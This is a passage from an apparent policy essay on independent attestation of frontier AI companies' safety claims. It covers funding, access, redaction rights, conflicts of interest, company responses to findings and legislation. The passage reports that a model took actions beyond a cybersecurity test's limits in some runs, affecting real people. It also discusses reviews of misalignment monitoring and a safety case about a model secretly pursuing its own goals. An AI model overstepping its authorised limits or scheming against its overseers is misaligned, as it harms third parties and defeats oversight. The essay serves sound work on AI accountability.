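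| Who pays | METR is a non-profit; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Anthropic | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Taxpayers |
| Who sets the scope | METR, within broad access agreed with Anthropic | Anthropic has announced red-teaming, alignment assessments and safeguard tests | Both agree on it; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | The institute, within the access it gets |
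| Who can redact | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | No common standard | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results about internal-only models | Depends on the agreement with the developer |
| Who publishes | METR, without a veto | Accenture has more limited rights than METR | Transluce | The institute and often the developer |

The evaluators' right to describe these limits is an important safeguard. METR can disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the redactions affected its main findings. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the organisation's four-month project at OpenAI.

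On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the AI safety pilot and that this might prevent a definitive finding. OpenAI may have good security reasons for the limits, but readers might never have learned of the limits from an ordinary system card.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this, but judges that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge.

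Government institutes can also publish results that embarrass a developer. On August 4, the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came out in October alongside a further report by the institute. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, so its report also exposed a weakness in its own procedures. The test ran without Anthropic's cyber safeguards, so it doesn't show how well they work. But readers could compare two accounts of the same events, which they can rarely do with a jailbreak test.

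Public funding doesn't guarantee publication, however, as CAISI's reported instructions to stop publishing suggest. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a summary of one developer's outside testing, lists both government institutes among the testers. It states that evaluators could publish independently only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work.

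### What access to withheld material adds

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outsider can learn from material the public can't see. The reviews concern misalignment and the automation of AI research, not jailbreaks, but they involve the same problem of judging a company's claims from an edited document.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. They read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far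 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A reader of the public version could have agreed with Anthropic for the wrong reason. The reason matters because a limit on capability disappears when the developer trains a better model, while good monitoring might continue to work. Someone examining a jailbreak claim could face the same problem if few attacks succeeded, but only because the model knew too little to be dangerous.

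The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication under the older terms that applied, but it requested no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR had much broader access for two studies published on November 5. Anthropic's public report had said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but it described a close call in the more reassuring way. In METR's *Review of the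 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

Broader access also gave Anthropic more to redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as investors trust an auditor whose working papers they never see.

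Sometimes an outside reviewer can find an error just by checking the developer's arithmetic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to support much. It agreed with the report's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

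A useful attestation should distinguish between whether a safeguard is strong and whether the developer's test shows that it is. An examiner might believe that a safeguard is strong and still refuse to certify the test as evidence of its strength.

### Who should pay

Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture is the most relevant to jailbreak claims because it covers safeguard tests. It also follows the auditee-pays model. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has to examine a company that is its client, its partner and an important supplier.

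Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in the same announcement, saying that the money should come from a pooled fund or government and that it was paying directly because neither source existed yet. In October it added that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine. As at audit firms, the executives in charge of the account may have more to lose than Accenture as a whole.

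Transluce accepts no payment for its OpenAI pilot. This removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but OpenAI still supplies the computing power and will decide whether to let the evaluators back for a longer assessment in 2027. Unpaid work is also hard to expand. A non-profit that takes no fees needs donors, who may lose interest or have their own opinions about AI companies.

In a pooled system, all developers would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body would assign an examiner at a fixed fee. A developer couldn't reward a favourable report or replace the examiner after a bad one. The experiment in Gujarat supports this design only in combination with repeat checks and higher fees.

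Money needn't be the obstacle. If six developers each needed four attestations a year at $2 million per attestation, the total would be $48 million. That is less than a quarter of the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest with Accenture, although that agreement covers much more than safeguards. Getting every developer to join would be harder. A voluntary fund would mostly attract companies that expect good results, so a law or large customers would probably have to require participation.

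Government funding would end any financial dependence on developers, but it would expose examiners to political pressure. A government that is promoting its own AI industry, or is in a dispute with one company, also has a stake in the result.

### Access, personal ties and scarce expertise

Critics doubt that an evaluator can be a check on a company that can end its access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not one. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to word its report gently if it expects to need access again.

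The new publication rights weaken this objection. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a harsh report, METR could tell the public, and Anthropic would appear to be hiding something. That prospect deters Anthropic only while customers and officials care. A contract could strengthen the deterrent by guaranteeing access for several years, listing the permitted reasons for ending access, and requiring the developer to publish its reason, but only a law could give an AI examiner the standing of a bank supervisor.

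Gyges also considers METR too close to the people it examines. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed accountants' independence rules, under which having lived with or dated someone at the client would generally count as a conflict.

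METR's published criticism of Anthropic shows that it can reach unwelcome conclusions despite these ties. It might still have been harsher without them, because people can be biased without knowing it. Recusal rules and cooling-off periods would help, and OpenAI's protocol for its four assessors includes sections on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But strict rules would exclude many of the people who understand these systems, since they often learned their skills at the leading developers or alongside people who work there.

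That shortage is by itself a serious objection. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of one safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing the argument, roughly four person-months in total.

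The reviewers lost some of that time because information was missing. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers wrote their own definition. They also couldn't tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also its tools and guardrails. A developer could supply such details quickly, and an examiner should be able to refuse to start without them.

If an attestation took four person-months, 24 a year would need the equivalent of eight full-time staff, not counting the red teams. Developers could spare that many people. It will be harder to find enough red-teamers who can break the strongest safeguards and don't already work for the developers. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation for auditors and partnerships between organisations with different skills. For example, an accounting firm could check the logs and invoices while a security firm ran the attacks.

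Access can't make up for poor methods either. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's programme that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### Unprovable claims and short deadlines

An attestation might mislead people by adding a respected signature to a test that can't prove that no universal jailbreak exists. A customer could easily read "1,000 hours, independently attested" as a guarantee, much as investors misread clean audits.

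The examiner can reduce this danger by attesting only to what happened in the test and stating the test's limits at the start of its opinion. It can also refuse to attest to claims that no evidence could settle. If examiners consistently refused to sign statements such as "our safeguards are robust", developers who wanted a signature would have to publish the hours, versions and thresholds that customers need.

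Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Cotra argues that companies don't yet make structured claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. METR was similarly cautious in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, saying that it had never meant to claim it was auditing anyone.

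This objection is weaker for jailbreaks. Researchers disagree about thresholds and grading, but an examiner can count hours, rerun an attack and read the answer. Safeguard claims would therefore be a sensible place to begin attestation, provided that readers don't take an opinion about jailbreaks as evidence that a model is safe in other ways. Cotra also prefers evidence that many people can inspect to the judgement of a few insiders. Developers should use attestation for what they can't safely publish, and not as an excuse to publish less.

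A three-month independent review may finish after the developer has replaced the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want periodic, deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and automatic checks of things that change quickly.

An examiner can also start work when the developer registers the test. It can then confirm the version and collect logs while the testers work, leaving mainly the regrading and fresh attacks for the end. If the developer insists on launching before these are complete, the examiner could offer limited assurance at launch and a full opinion within two months. Until then, the developer would have to show the limited-assurance label in its advertising, because otherwise it would have little reason to help finish the work.

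Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix flaws before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a working jailbreak, but it should have a fixed limit, and assessors should be able to report immediately that the developer failed the test.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

An accurate report protects nobody if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for public evidence of what companies did with outside findings. It collects 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classifies 211 of them as adverse findings that concern an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under the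 developer's own framework.

Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers had visibly taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

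The 86% of serious findings counted as having no response may include some that companies addressed. A developer that quietly fixed a flaw, or credited unnamed testers with finding it, would count as not responding. Developers may also keep a repair vague for security reasons. But outsiders, including the next evaluator, can't distinguish a company that fixed a flaw without telling anyone from one that did nothing.

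One recommendation is to adopt formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying repairs, modelled on those in other industries. In American transport safety, for example, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board and must give reasons for rejecting it. An AI developer could similarly state within a set time whether it had fixed a jailbreak, disputed the finding or accepted the risk, without describing the attack. The examiner would then test any repair on the deployed product and report whether it worked.

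### Legal requirements and proposals

The EU's Code of Practice goes furthest towards requiring outside evaluation. Companies that sign it promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The two main exceptions are for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the code's conditions, and for companies that have searched for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. The company makes the first judgement about whether either exception applies, so part of the conflict of interest remains.

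The code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and not much time. An evaluator could therefore satisfy the code without seeing a developer's unpublished jailbreak tests.

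The EU's AI Act gives regulators a stronger tool. Its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for example when a company's documents don't settle whether it is complying. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code. It chooses the experts, and the company risks a fine if it refuses them. But this power is for investigating particular cases, and it doesn't require an independent opinion on each new system card.

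California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators, but they can comply by reporting that they involved none. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the law. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on developers' own reports.

At the federal level, the June executive order left pre-release testing voluntary, while the draft Great American AI Act would require independent audits. A Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying their most advanced systems. Using government testers would remove the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their own auditors, but the bill would give one department great power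 over releases.

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic announced in October that it had signed, and OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of meeting that commitment. The pledge does not specify which claims the evaluators will check. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks were fuller than before but sometimes still lacked genuinely independent audits. It credited Anthropic with a commitment to outside audits.

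A legal duty to hire an auditor would achieve little without standards for the audit. A company could comply by hiring a friendly firm to check that the company had followed a procedure it wrote itself. Several groups have begun to write standards, each from its own point of view. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include the large developers, has described how its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate". The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for evaluators' work. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot.

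Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that such a body would also need protection from political pressure.

Even without such a body, governments, as large buyers of AI, could ask for an independent opinion on a specific safeguard claim before signing a contract. They could also bar the supplier from choosing the examiner or editing the conclusion.
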